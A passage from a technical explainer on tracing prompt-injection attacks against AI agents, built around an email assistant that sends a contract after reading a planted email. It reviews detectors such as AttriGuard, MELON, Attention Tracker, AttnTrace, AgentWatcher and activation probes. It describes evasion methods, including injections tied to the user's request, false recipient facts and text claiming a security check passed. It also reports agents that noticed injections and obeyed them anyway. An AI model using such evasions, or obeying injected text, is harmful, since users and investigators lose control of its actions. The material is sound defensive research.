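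After 200 attempts, the attacker had beaten AttriGuard in four of 61 cases and MELON in 50. The 95 percent interval for the attacker's success rate against AttriGuard is wide, from about 2 to 16 percent, but the gap between the two methods is clear.

One likely reason for the gap is that MELON's test works only if the planted text produces the same call without the user's request. An attacker can tie the planted instruction to the request, so that the call doesn't reappear when MELON hides the request. An investigator who used only this test would then wrongly conclude that the request caused the call. AttriGuard leaves the request in place, and the attacker has to find wording that still works after the rewriting has removed its commands.

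Error rates in an investigation may differ from these figures. The attacker in these tests could see the guard's decisions and try again, but someone who planted E3 gets no such feedback from an investigator who starts work the next morning. The investigator can also run both tests many times. The main danger is that text designed to get past the agent's guard will also get past an investigator who uses the same test, so it makes sense to use a different one.

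### Injected goals that resemble the user's task

All the attacks that beat AttriGuard had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more detailed information, because agents often look things up while working on a task. This hint contained no command for AttriGuard to weaken, so the agent still visited the site in the rerun.

He et al. argue that AttriGuard did not attribute these calls wrongly. In their view, the planted text exerted no extra control because the user's task could plausibly authorize the visit. The remaining problem was one of authorization, much like delegation, and causal attribution can't establish whether outside content is genuine.

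Their reply is sound under their definition of attribution. AttriGuard measures whether the call depended on the text's force as an instruction, and it didn't. But the text did cause the visit in the ordinary sense, since the agent is unlikely to have gone to that site without reading about it. An investigator who reported only that the call was "intent-supported" would leave out the attacker's role. The low success rate is also partly due to AgentDojo, where few of the attackers' goals look like part of the user's task. A test set with more such goals would probably produce more failures.

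AgentSentry has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tried 36 attacks aimed at its mechanisms, and 19 of them worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of the 19. In the other two, the planted text gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction to remove.

Suppose the user in the running case had instead written "send the contract to our auditor," and E3 had contained only a notice that the auditor had a new email address. The assistant would send the contract to that address in nearly every rerun, with or without the rewriting, and both AttriGuard and AgentSentry would probably clear the call. The investigator could still change the address in E3 to a harmless one and run the assistant again. If the contract then goes to the new address, E3 determined the destination. But reruns cannot show whether the original address belongs to the auditor. To find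 that out, the investigator has to ask the auditor, using contact details that did not come from the email.

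## Attention as evidence of what the agent was following

Someone with access to the model's weights can also examine its internal computations during the recorded run, without changing the context. Language models compute *attention weights*, which control how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next step. If the assistant's attention was mostly on E3 when it sent the contract, that seems to point to E3 as the cause. The strength of this evidence depends on which attention weights the investigator reads and from what point in the run.

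### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and it consists of many *heads* working in parallel. As Shilov, Yang and colleagues set out in *Heads of Security* (2026), each head turns the current token's vector into a query q, and every token's vector so far into a key k and a value v. The weight on token j is

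a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q·k_i / √d)

where d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, and the total feeds into the current token's vector.

Suppose q·k/√d is 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head's weights always add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

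Some heads copy earlier text, while others matter more for following instructions. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total, so anyone who reports "the model's attention" has chosen which heads to count. Many heads also put a lot of weight on *attention sinks*, which are tokens with little content of their own, such as the marker that starts the text or a period. As a result, the weights on the user's request and the tool output usually add up to much less than 1.

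### The focus score and Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain heads put less weight on the original instruction when the data contains an injection, and more on the planted instruction. They call this the distraction effect. Their detector reads the weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to write. For each head, it computes a *focus score*:

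FS = A(I) / [A(I) + A(D)]

A(I) is the head's total attention weight on the instruction, and A(D) is its total attention weight on the data. The detector averages the score over a few selected heads and reports an injection if the average falls below a threshold. The published code uses this formula for the score, but the detector's paper uses A(I) alone, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*.

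Attention Tracker selects a head if

(clean mean − k × clean SD) > (attacked mean + k × attacked SD)

where the means and standard deviations (SD) describe the head's scores on clean and attacked examples, and k is normally 4. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on clean text with an SD of 0.03, and 0.30 on attacked text with an SD of 0.04. The left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.46, so the rule selects the head. If the second SD were 0.05, the right side would be 0.50 and the rule would reject it.

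The examples for this step are very simple. Hung and colleagues took 30 sentences written by GPT-4, instructed the model to say a certain word, and made the attacked versions by adding an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. On Llama-3-8B, the rule kept about 0.3 percent of the heads. Using only these heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, a standard set of injections, compared with 0.821 when averaging all the heads.

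Hung and colleagues claimed that the same heads work on other datasets and against other attacks, so nobody has to select them again. In their tests on two datasets and five models, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. They found that attacks with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. But in all these tests, the model received one instruction and one piece of text in a single turn, and used no tools.

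### Three invented cases

Suppose the selected heads give these average weights in three situations:

| Data the model has read | Weight on the request | Weight on the data | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clean email | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Injected email | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Long harmless tool output | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.35 would clear the short email and flag the other two. No threshold can separate the injected email from the long tool output, because their scores are identical. Using A(I) alone would be worse, since the harmless tool output, at 0.05, would look slightly more like an attack than the injected email, at 0.06.

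A long output can get a low focus score even if none of its tokens gets much attention. For example, 2,000 tokens with an average attention weight of 0.0001 have a total weight of 0.20. Hung and colleagues considered this problem, but when they lengthened the data in a test on Llama 3, the attention on the instruction fell only slightly.

An investigator can control for length by replacing E3 with an ordinary email of the same length and computing the score again. If the score rises from 0.20 to 0.45, something in E3 was drawing attention away from the user's request. If it stays near 0.20, the low score is no evidence against E3.

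### Attention Tracker on agents

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee published the first test of Attention Tracker on AgentDojo. They measured attention at the step where the agent processes the tool result containing the injection, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They also fixed an error in the original code that had misaligned the boundaries between instruction and data.

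With heads selected on the simple GPT-4 sentences, Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset but 0.57 on AgentDojo, slightly better than guessing. The AgentDojo results ranged from 0.83 for Gemma to 0.39 for Qwen, where attacked runs usually had *higher* focus scores than harmless ones. AgentDojo's tool outputs were much longer than the deepset texts. On Llama, the scores of harmless and attacked runs largely overlapped, as in the invented cases.

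Kawasaki and Lee proposed a replacement called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight of

w = (attacked mean − clean mean) / (clean variance + attacked variance)

AttnDA multiplies each attention head's focus score by a weight w and adds up the results. A higher total means an attack is more likely. A head gets a larger weight if its score changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. A small correction keeps the weights stable.

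They also tested a classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its attention. The table gives average AUROCs over the five models.

| Method | Training data | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Simple sentences | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AttnDA | Simple sentences | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Attention Tracker | Same dataset as the test | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
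| AttnDA | Same dataset as the test | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Activation classifier | Same dataset as the test | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

AttnDA did very well on AgentDojo when trained on other AgentDojo examples, but its AUROC there was only 0.62 to 0.65 when it was trained on one of the other datasets. The activation classifier transferred less well. Its AUROC averaged 0.58 when the training and test datasets differed, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. Kawasaki and Lee suspect that activations contain more detail about particular examples, such as keywords, which a classifier can learn instead of the general pattern.

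An investigator will rarely have labeled attacks from the deployment where the incident happened, so the results for training on other data are the more realistic guide. Those results are too weak to support a verdict on a single run.

The good results on LLMail-Inject also need some caution, because they may be partly due to email length. The dataset contained only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee had a language model remove the injection from each email to produce a harmless version. This made the harmless emails shorter, and shorter data tends to raise the focus score.

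### Heads whose focus rises under attack

Attention Tracker assumes that an injection pulls attention away from the user's request. Kawasaki and Lee found that on AgentDojo, 41.7 percent of Qwen's heads instead put a larger share of their attention on the request in attacked runs. These heads made up 27.1 percent of AttnDA's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6 percent when AttnDA was trained on any of the other datasets. Attention Tracker's selection rule discards all of them.

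An invented example with two heads shows why they can help. Under attack, head A's average focus score falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and head B's rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Suppose their variances give them weights of −10 and +10.

| Data | Head A | Head B | AttnDA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clean email | 0.60 | 0.30 | −6 + 3 = −3 |
| Injected email | 0.40 | 0.40 | −4 + 4 = 0 |
| Long harmless tool output | 0.40 | 0.20 | −4 + 2 = −2 |

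Head A's score alone can't distinguish the injected email from the long output, because both lower it. Adding head B's score distinguishes them, because the long output lowers that score too, while the injection raises it. A threshold of −1 would classify all three cases correctly.

Kawasaki and Lee do not establish why some heads behave this way, and which heads do so seems to depend heavily on the data. The weights that AttnDA learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those it learned from the other datasets, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means unrelated. Weights learned from different random samples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80.

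The AgentDojo evidence is thin. It comes from 51 samples, all from the banking and Slack tasks because longer inputs did not fit in GPU memory, and some of the 51 were used for training rather than testing. The 95 percent interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from about 0.84 to 1.00, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so little data. About a quarter of the Qwen heads also switched between rising and falling across random resamples too often to classify with confidence. The five models are small and date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that run most agents today.

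### Detecting an injection that the model ignored

An investigator who has already found E3 in the log doesn't need a detector for it. Attention may be more useful for the harder question of whether the model followed E3.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested Attention Tracker on two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 texts with injections and 1,000 harmless ones, then had a language model judge whether each response followed the planted instruction. The table shows how well Attention Tracker separated the harmless texts from the attacks the model followed and from those it didn't.

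| Model | AUROC for successful attacks | AUROC for unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

Attention Tracker was much better at detecting injections that worked than ones that failed. Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a model has to use information from the planted text to follow it, and the focus score measures that flow of information fairly directly. *AlignSentinel* (2026) and *BASIS* (2026) look for more detail in the same kind of signal. *AlignSentinel* argues that averaging a few heads discards much of the information in the attention weights, so it trains a classifier on all of them. *BASIS* trains one classifier to detect an injection and another to detect a breach, meaning an injection that worked.

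Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, so the successful attacks had different wording. The rewriting probably isn't the main explanation for the gap, because rewritten attacks made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of 800 on Qwen, where the gap was about as large.

These results are still not enough for an investigator, because Gupta and Tembey compared each group of attacks with harmless text and did not report how well the score separates successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. They also tested only single responses to clearly labeled text, without tools.

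Greater accuracy would not let Attention Tracker distinguish a run that sent the contract from a run with the same context that did not, because it reads the attention weights before the model has written anything. The context-only detectors that Jia and colleagues describe have the same limit. The score can help show that E3 put the assistant at risk of being hijacked, but not that this happened in the recorded run. To show that, the investigator has to measure attention from the tool call itself.

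### AttnTrace: ranking passages by their attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measures attention from the output and ranks the passages in the context by how much they receive. The same group developed TracLLM, which searches long contexts by removing passages, and designed AttnTrace as a faster alternative. AttnTrace takes the instruction, the context and the finished output, and averages the attention from every output token over all heads and layers.

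Averaging the attention weights over a whole passage gives a poor score, because most of the weight falls on a few tokens. Suppose a planted passage has five tokens with a weight of 0.010 and 95 with a weight of 0.0002. Its average is about 0.0007, lower than that of a harmless passage whose 100 tokens each have a weight of 0.0008. AttnTrace instead averages only the five highest weights in each passage, which gives 0.010 for the planted passage and 0.0008 for the harmless one.

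Duplicates are also a problem because a head's weights add up to 1, so two copies of an instruction each get less attention than one would alone. AttnTrace therefore averages the scores from 30 random selections, each containing 40 percent of the passages. With 50 passages, a selection that contains one copy leaves out the other about 61 percent of the time.

The default settings would need changing for the running case, because 40 percent of four emails rounds down to one, so AttnTrace would score each email by itself. That works for an instruction pasted into both E2 and E3, but if the instruction were split between them, the investigator should also score the emails together.

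Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on the long documents they had used for TracLLM, with five copies of a planted instruction in each. They also tested it on false documents planted to make a model answer a question wrongly. The ranges below cover three datasets for each kind of attack, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model.

| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Recall, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false documents | Seconds |
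|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 | 2–3 | 0.75–0.87 | 1 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.83 | 4–5 | 0.74–0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.77–0.84 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.78–0.85 | 19–44 | 0.89–0.96 | 6–9 |

AttnTrace was about 15 times faster than TracLLM and at least as accurate. But for planted instructions, it was barely better than the simple test of giving the model one passage at a time. Its advantage was clearer for the false documents. This matters because some attacks state a false fact, such as a new address for the auditor, and contain no instruction to detect. When two texts together caused the output, AttnTrace found at least 98 percent of those texts.

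These tests suited an attention method because the planted text contained the wrong answer word for word. Some attention heads specialize in copying, so a passage that supplies the words of an output will receive a lot of attention. In the running case, high attention from the send to E3 might reflect only the copied address, so the investigator should measure attention from the sending tool's name separately, as with leave-one-out scores.

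A case study in the same paper comes closer to showing how an instruction can influence the output without being copied into it. A withdrawn research paper of about 18,000 words contained a hidden instruction to give it a positive review. GPT-4o-mini reviewed it favorably, and AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the hidden instruction first. This is only one case, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the model would have praised the paper without the instruction.

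GPT-4o-mini's attention weights aren't public, so this test used Llama-3.1-8B as a proxy. In a larger test on six closed and open models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same proxy found between 87 and 92 percent of the planted passages. Attack success rates ranged from 38 to 82 percent, and removing the five passages the proxy ranked highest cut them to at most 3 percent. This drop is good evidence that the proxy found the right passages, but that evidence comes from removing the passages, not from the attention weights. A proxy's attention weights and leave-one-out scores can both differ from those of the agent's own model.

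AttnTrace also worked on a healthcare agent that had retrieved 50 records from its memory, three of them planted. It found at least 94 percent of the planted records across five kinds of attack, and removing the five records it ranked highest cut the attacks' success rate from between 76 and 93 percent to at most 7 percent. Like TracLLM, however, it always returns a fixed number of passages, even if no passage in the context caused the output.

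Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat AttnTrace by optimizing 20 tokens of the planted text to produce the wrong answer while drawing little attention. On 50 test questions, AttnTrace identified the planted text every time the attack worked. An attack optimized only to avoid attention succeeded less often, and in one version only 28 percent of the time. It seems hard to steer a model with text that it barely attends to. But the attack minimized average attention over the whole planted text, while AttnTrace scores only the five tokens that draw the most attention. An attack aimed at those five might do better.

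AttnTrace can also reduce Attention Tracker's weakness on long texts. In one test on a basic injection, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.70 when it was given the whole context in large chunks, and 0.95 when it was given only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest.

### AgentWatcher: locating the text, then judging it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to find the text behind an action. Finding that text does not settle whether it was an injection, so a second language model, the monitor, judges that.

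AgentWatcher averages the attention from the agent's action to each token of the outside text, again over all the heads. It finds the stretch of 10 tokens with the highest average and extracts it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. It repeats this until it has three extracts that don't overlap, which total 630 tokens. The monitor then receives these extracts, the user's task, the action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It answers yes or no and quotes the planted instruction if it finds one.

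If the outside text is shorter than 630 tokens, AgentWatcher passes all of it to the monitor. The four emails in the running case could easily be that short, and then the attention step would not help link E3 to the send.

On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22 percent to at most 1 percent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73 to 71 percent. But the monitor blocked attacks just as well when it read the whole context, so the AgentDojo result is almost no evidence of how accurately attention located the injection. Attention helped more on some long documents. In a code-completion test, for instance, 3 percent of simple attacks succeeded with the attention step and 10 percent without it.

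Each check took 8.2 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking only risky actions, but the delay would hardly matter in an investigation.

A larger problem for attribution is that the monitor's instructions require it to report any injection in the extracts, even if the agent's action was a correct step in the user's task. In one example, the monitor reported planted text demanding a payment while the agent was only looking up a date. A yes therefore means that the extracts contain an injection, not that the injection caused the action.

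The rules can also wrongly clear harmful content. One rule treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. The user in the running case asked the assistant to deal with today's unread mail, which includes E3, so a literal reading of the rule would clear E3. Wang and colleagues let users change the rules, and an investigator would have to replace this one with a more precise description of what the user delegated.

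They also describe a false alarm. A user wanted to buy a set of pencils, and the agent was checking a one-time password for the purchase. An unrelated email from Alice asked for a light bulb and supplied the login for her own account. The monitor reported Alice's request as an injection. The request looked suspicious, but it was harmless, and the agent was not acting on it.

In adaptive tests, attackers added text such as a claim that the content had already passed a security check, or used programs that repeatedly revised the injection to fool both the agent and the monitor. Between 3 and 9 percent of the attacks succeeded. These tests used the code-completion dataset and targeted the monitor's judgment, so they don't show how well AgentWatcher's attention step would withstand an attack aimed at it.

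### Whether attention shows causation

Since before the current generation of models, researchers have argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) summarizes the dispute. Jain and Wallace showed that changing a model's attention weights often had little effect on its predictions, which suggests that the weights do not explain them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this result did not rule out attention as an explanation. Most of that research was on models that classify text rather than write it.

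Shilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from recent models. Their defense leaves the model's existing weights unchanged and adds a learned *gate* to each attention head, which reduces the head's attention to text from particular sources. If a head splits its attention equally between the user's request and a tool output, and the gate multiplies the tool output's share by 0.1, the shares after renormalizing are 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, for the request and 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, for the tool output.

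These gates cut the success rate of the strongest trained attacker from 99 to 1 percent on Llama-3.3-70B and from 97 to 10 percent on GPT-OSS-20B. Since the gates changed only attention, attention to outside text must be one of the ways injections take effect. Attackers with full access to the gated GPT-OSS-20B could still succeed half the time, though they needed about three times as much computation.

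But Shilov and colleagues changed attention throughout the model and measured the effect over many attacks. They did not show that a high attention weight in a single run identifies the cause of a particular action. Their gates also leave some heads free to read outside text, because the model needs that text for legitimate work. Even an assistant that only summarizes E3 has to attend to it, so a high weight is not enough to tell whether an assistant obeyed the email or only used it as information.

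A low weight can also be misleading. By the later layers, a token's vector contains information from earlier tokens. The send might therefore draw on E3 indirectly, through the period at the end of the email, the lunch invitation that follows it, or a note in the assistant's own reasoning. The attention from the send to the words of E3 would then understate E3's influence.

A stronger test is to change the attention and see whether the action changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that removing a head gives better causal evidence than reading its attention weights, although removal can put the model into states that don't normally occur, and one head may serve several purposes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes these tests as causally rigorous but computationally demanding.

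For a single incident, the investigator could set the attention from the send to E3 to zero in every head and measure how much the probability of the send falls. To remove E3's indirect influence through other tokens as well, they would have to block every later token from attending to E3. That test is almost the same as deleting E3 from the context, which is simpler and does not require access to the model's weights.

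## Detecting injected instructions from the model's activations

Attention weights show how much each token feeds into a later one, but not what information it passes on. That information ends up in the activations, the vectors the model computes for each token. An investigator with access to the model's weights can replay the saved context, record the activations and look for signs that the assistant had read an injection.

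### Activations and linear probes

The numbers in these vectors are the model's *activations*, and the vector for one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images as well as text, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so it computes about 100,000 activations for every token.

Nobody can interpret that many numbers by eye, so researchers train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to do it. A linear probe computes

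z = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns z into a probability. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from moments with and without an injection, and a program adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and a constant of −1. Then z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.65. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the probe would flag this hidden state.

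That 0.65 is the chance that the context contains an injection only if attacks are as common in the case at hand as in the training examples. Training can also pick up any difference that separates the two groups of examples, even one unrelated to injections.

### TaskTracker: comparing activations before and after reading

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, presented an early detector of this kind, TaskTracker, for models that answer a request with the help of an outside document. It works in four steps:

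1. Give the model the user's request alone, inside a template that asks it to list the requests it is about to carry out. Record the hidden states of the last token, before the model writes anything.
2. Do the same with the request and the outside text together.
3. Subtract the first set of hidden states from the second.
4. Apply a linear probe to the difference.

Subtracting the activation before the document is read from the activation after it removes much of what is particular to the user's request. Suppose one activation is 1.0 after Ann's request and 2.5 after Bob's. A clean document raises it by 0.1 and an injected one by 1.4. The raw value is then 2.4 for Ann's injected document and 2.6 for Bob's clean one, so any threshold low enough to flag Ann's would also flag Bob's. The differences are 1.4 and 0.1, which a threshold can easily separate.

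Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on encyclopedia-style paragraphs, some with an unrelated task inserted, such as a trivia question. The test data included malicious instructions, which were absent from the training data. On six models of the time, probing the best layer gave an AUROC between 0.994 and 0.999, while probing the earliest layer gave only 0.62 to 0.83.

The AUROC on one model fell to 0.934 on a private test set with longer documents, several languages, encoded text and subtler injections. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. These 2024 results come from models that answered a single request and used no tools.

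TaskTracker could help locate an injection as well as detect one. A second version measures the distance between the two sets of hidden states, and Abdelnabi and colleagues recomputed that distance after every word of a document. The distance stayed low in clean text and began to climb where the planted instruction started. An investigator could run the four emails through the assistant's model in the same way and check whether the distance climbs at E3.

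A climb in distance would still not show that the assistant obeyed E3. Abdelnabi and colleagues found about the same distances for injected tasks the models carried out as for those they ignored. They regard this as an advantage, because a defense can detect the instruction without predicting whether the attack will work. They also count it as a fault when a model follows any instruction in outside text, even a harmless one. An investigator can't adopt that rule, because users sometimes ask the assistant to follow such instructions, as with the to-do list.

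### Exposure signals in agents

An agent's context usually contains more than one request and one document. In August 2026, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reported tests of linear probes on eight open models running AgentDojo tasks. The models ranged from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3).

The researchers read the hidden state just before the agent's reply begins. They labeled that state positive if the most recent tool result contained an injection, and negative otherwise. An investigator therefore has to apply the probe right after the call that reads the mail. If the assistant had read E3, fetched the contract in a separate step and then sent it, the state just before the send would count as negative, because the latest tool result would be the contract.

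The researchers split the data by type of situation to test whether the probes generalized to new ones. Four sets of operator instructions, four simulated environments and six styles of attack gave 92 usable combinations. The researchers trained the probes on eight of these and kept 16 for the strictest test, in which the instructions, environment and attack were all new to the probe. The AUROC on that test was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported results from whichever layer scored best on that same test.

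The probes also transferred in other ways:

- A probe for Qwen3-8B that had seen only English runs scored 0.940 on Chinese ones, and a probe trained on Chinese scored 0.953 on English. Within one language, the scores were about 0.975.
- Without retraining, the English probe reached 0.965 on a mix of InjecAgent and AgentDyn. The activation classifier that Kawasaki and Lee tested transferred far worse, perhaps because they had so few training examples.
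- Qwen3-8B could process the logs of other agents, and its probe then did about as well as each agent's own.

The last result would be most useful to an investigator whose agent runs on a closed model, because a small open model could stand in for the closed one. But the small model's activations show only that it processes the text like an injection, not what happened inside the agent's own model.

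The same researchers tried to find out what the probes were detecting. They wrote 128 candidate descriptions, put each to the model as a two-way choice at the start of its reasoning, and checked how closely the model's answers followed the probe's scores. The description "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first for any model, and for one it ranked 87th. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which many harmless tool outputs also contain.

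### A strong signal and an unsafe action

A model can follow an injected instruction even when its activations clearly indicate the injection. In the August study, a language model repeatedly rewrote injections until they succeeded against the agent. The probes detected these successful attacks almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B.

They then read what the agents had written at 634 moments where the probe correctly detected an injection. In the two main kinds of failure, the agent either never mentioned the risk in its reasoning or recognized it and went ahead anyway. The signal also seems to be present before a raw language model is trained to be an assistant, since probes on the raw versions of two Qwen models scored 0.964 and 0.945.

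Whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, the researchers started the agent's reasoning with a short passage about not following injected instructions, and kept doing so for the next three turns. On a set of difficult attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2 to 2.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The signal can therefore be useful to a defense, but it had not stopped the agents from obeying without this added passage.

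In the running case, then, a high probe score right after the assistant read the mail would not show that E3 caused the send.

### What a probe can learn instead

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) reports that a detector could score almost as well as the probe without looking at the model or reading any text. The probe's AUROC of 0.97 alone therefore doesn't show that it recognizes injections. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the count of tool outputs so far. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, of the latest tool output and of all the tool outputs together.

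In the standard test, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the linear probes. The four position numbers alone gave 0.80 to 0.86. They work because researchers usually take the positive examples from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable steps and make the tool output longer, so position and length indicate which examples are positive.

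A *shortcut* is a feature that separates the examples but isn't what the probe is meant to detect. The August researchers had argued that their probes did not depend much on shortcuts, because the gap between training and test scores shrank as they added training data. Kale and Vishwanath point out that new test data cannot expose a shortcut that is present in both the training and test data, as position in the conversation is.

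Their remedy is to compare each attack with cases that differ from it in only one respect. In the attacked version of AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the bill file contains a block of text, signed with the user's name, that orders a transfer to the attacker's account. Kale and Vishwanath built four other versions of the moment after the agent opens the file:

- The *clean twin* has the ordinary bill with no injection.
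- The *harmless look-alike* has the same formatted block and signature, but the block says only that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The *harmless instruction* is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The *plain-text attack* orders the transfer without any special formatting.

They used the August study's method to train probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. At the default threshold of 0.5, these standard probes flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes, even in applications included in the training data. So in most cases the probe would still have flagged the bill if it had contained no injection.

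The probes still usually scored the attack higher than its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven-number classifier on these pairs. But position and formatting raised the scores of harmless moments so much that the default threshold was nearly useless.

### Training on matched examples

Kale and Vishwanath then added such cases to the training data. They used clean twins, look-alikes and all other moments from the clean runs as negative examples, and plain-text attacks as positive ones, so position and formatting no longer distinguished the positive examples from the negative ones. They used the harmless instructions only for testing.

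The table compares the standard probes with the matched ones. Each figure is the median percentage flagged across the six models at the default threshold. The training data included the "familiar" applications but not the "new" ones. Even for the familiar applications, almost all the users' tasks in the test were new.

| Test case | Standard, familiar | Matched, familiar | Standard, new | Matched, new |
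|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Plain-text attack | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

In familiar applications, the matched probes raised far fewer false alarms and caught nearly as many plain-text attacks. The AUROC for attacks against their clean twins rose to 0.98. Kale and Vishwanath also changed how they fitted the probe, but a probe fitted the new way on the old data still flagged 59 percent of twins and 95 percent of look-alikes. Most of the improvement therefore came from the matched examples.

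Both kinds of negative example were necessary. Adding only twins to the training data cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57 to 22 percent, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89 percent. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes to 12 percent, but the probe still flagged 37 percent of twins. Clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than twins, so an investigator who trains a probe should run the same tasks without injections and not just collect harmless logs.

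The correction for formatting is incomplete because all the look-alikes in the training data used one style of block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack styles, such as a line beginning with "TODO:", the matched probes flagged 49 percent of them in familiar applications. Some of the probes' success in familiar applications may also depend on the attacker's bank account or email address, which AgentDojo reuses across many attacks.

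### New applications

An investigator will often have to use a probe on an application that was not in its training data. On such applications, false alarms stayed low, but the matched probes flagged only 58 percent of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. E3 has no special formatting, so it counts as plain text. If the probe had not been trained on data from the company's email assistant, its failure to flag E3 would be weak evidence that E3 was harmless.

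The threshold is part of the problem. The matched probes gave lower scores overall, but they still scored plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probes did (0.85 against 0.78). Setting the threshold so that the probe flags 1 percent of normal tool outputs can adjust for this, and it requires no examples of attacks. With a threshold based on the training applications, the matched probes caught a median of 82 percent of the successful attacks in new applications, and the standard probes caught 80 percent. With a threshold based on the new application's own traffic, the matched probes caught 74 percent and the standard probes caught 87 percent.

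That reversal makes sense because a threshold strict enough to let 99 percent of normal outputs through is already higher than most clean twins' scores, so the position shortcut does little harm. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the choice of probe. Results also differed widely between models. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean twins in new applications, the matched probe caught 96 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31 percent on Qwen3.5-9B.

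Kale and Vishwanath also tried a detector that uses only the words and word pairs in the latest tool output, with no activations. After training on the matched examples, it distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.99 in both settings. It was worse on plain-text attacks, and in new applications it caught only 38 percent of successful attacks with the threshold from the training applications. But on AgentDojo, at least, much of what a probe detects can be seen in the wording of the text. An investigator who has read E3 closely may learn little more from the activations.

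### Agents that work from screenshots

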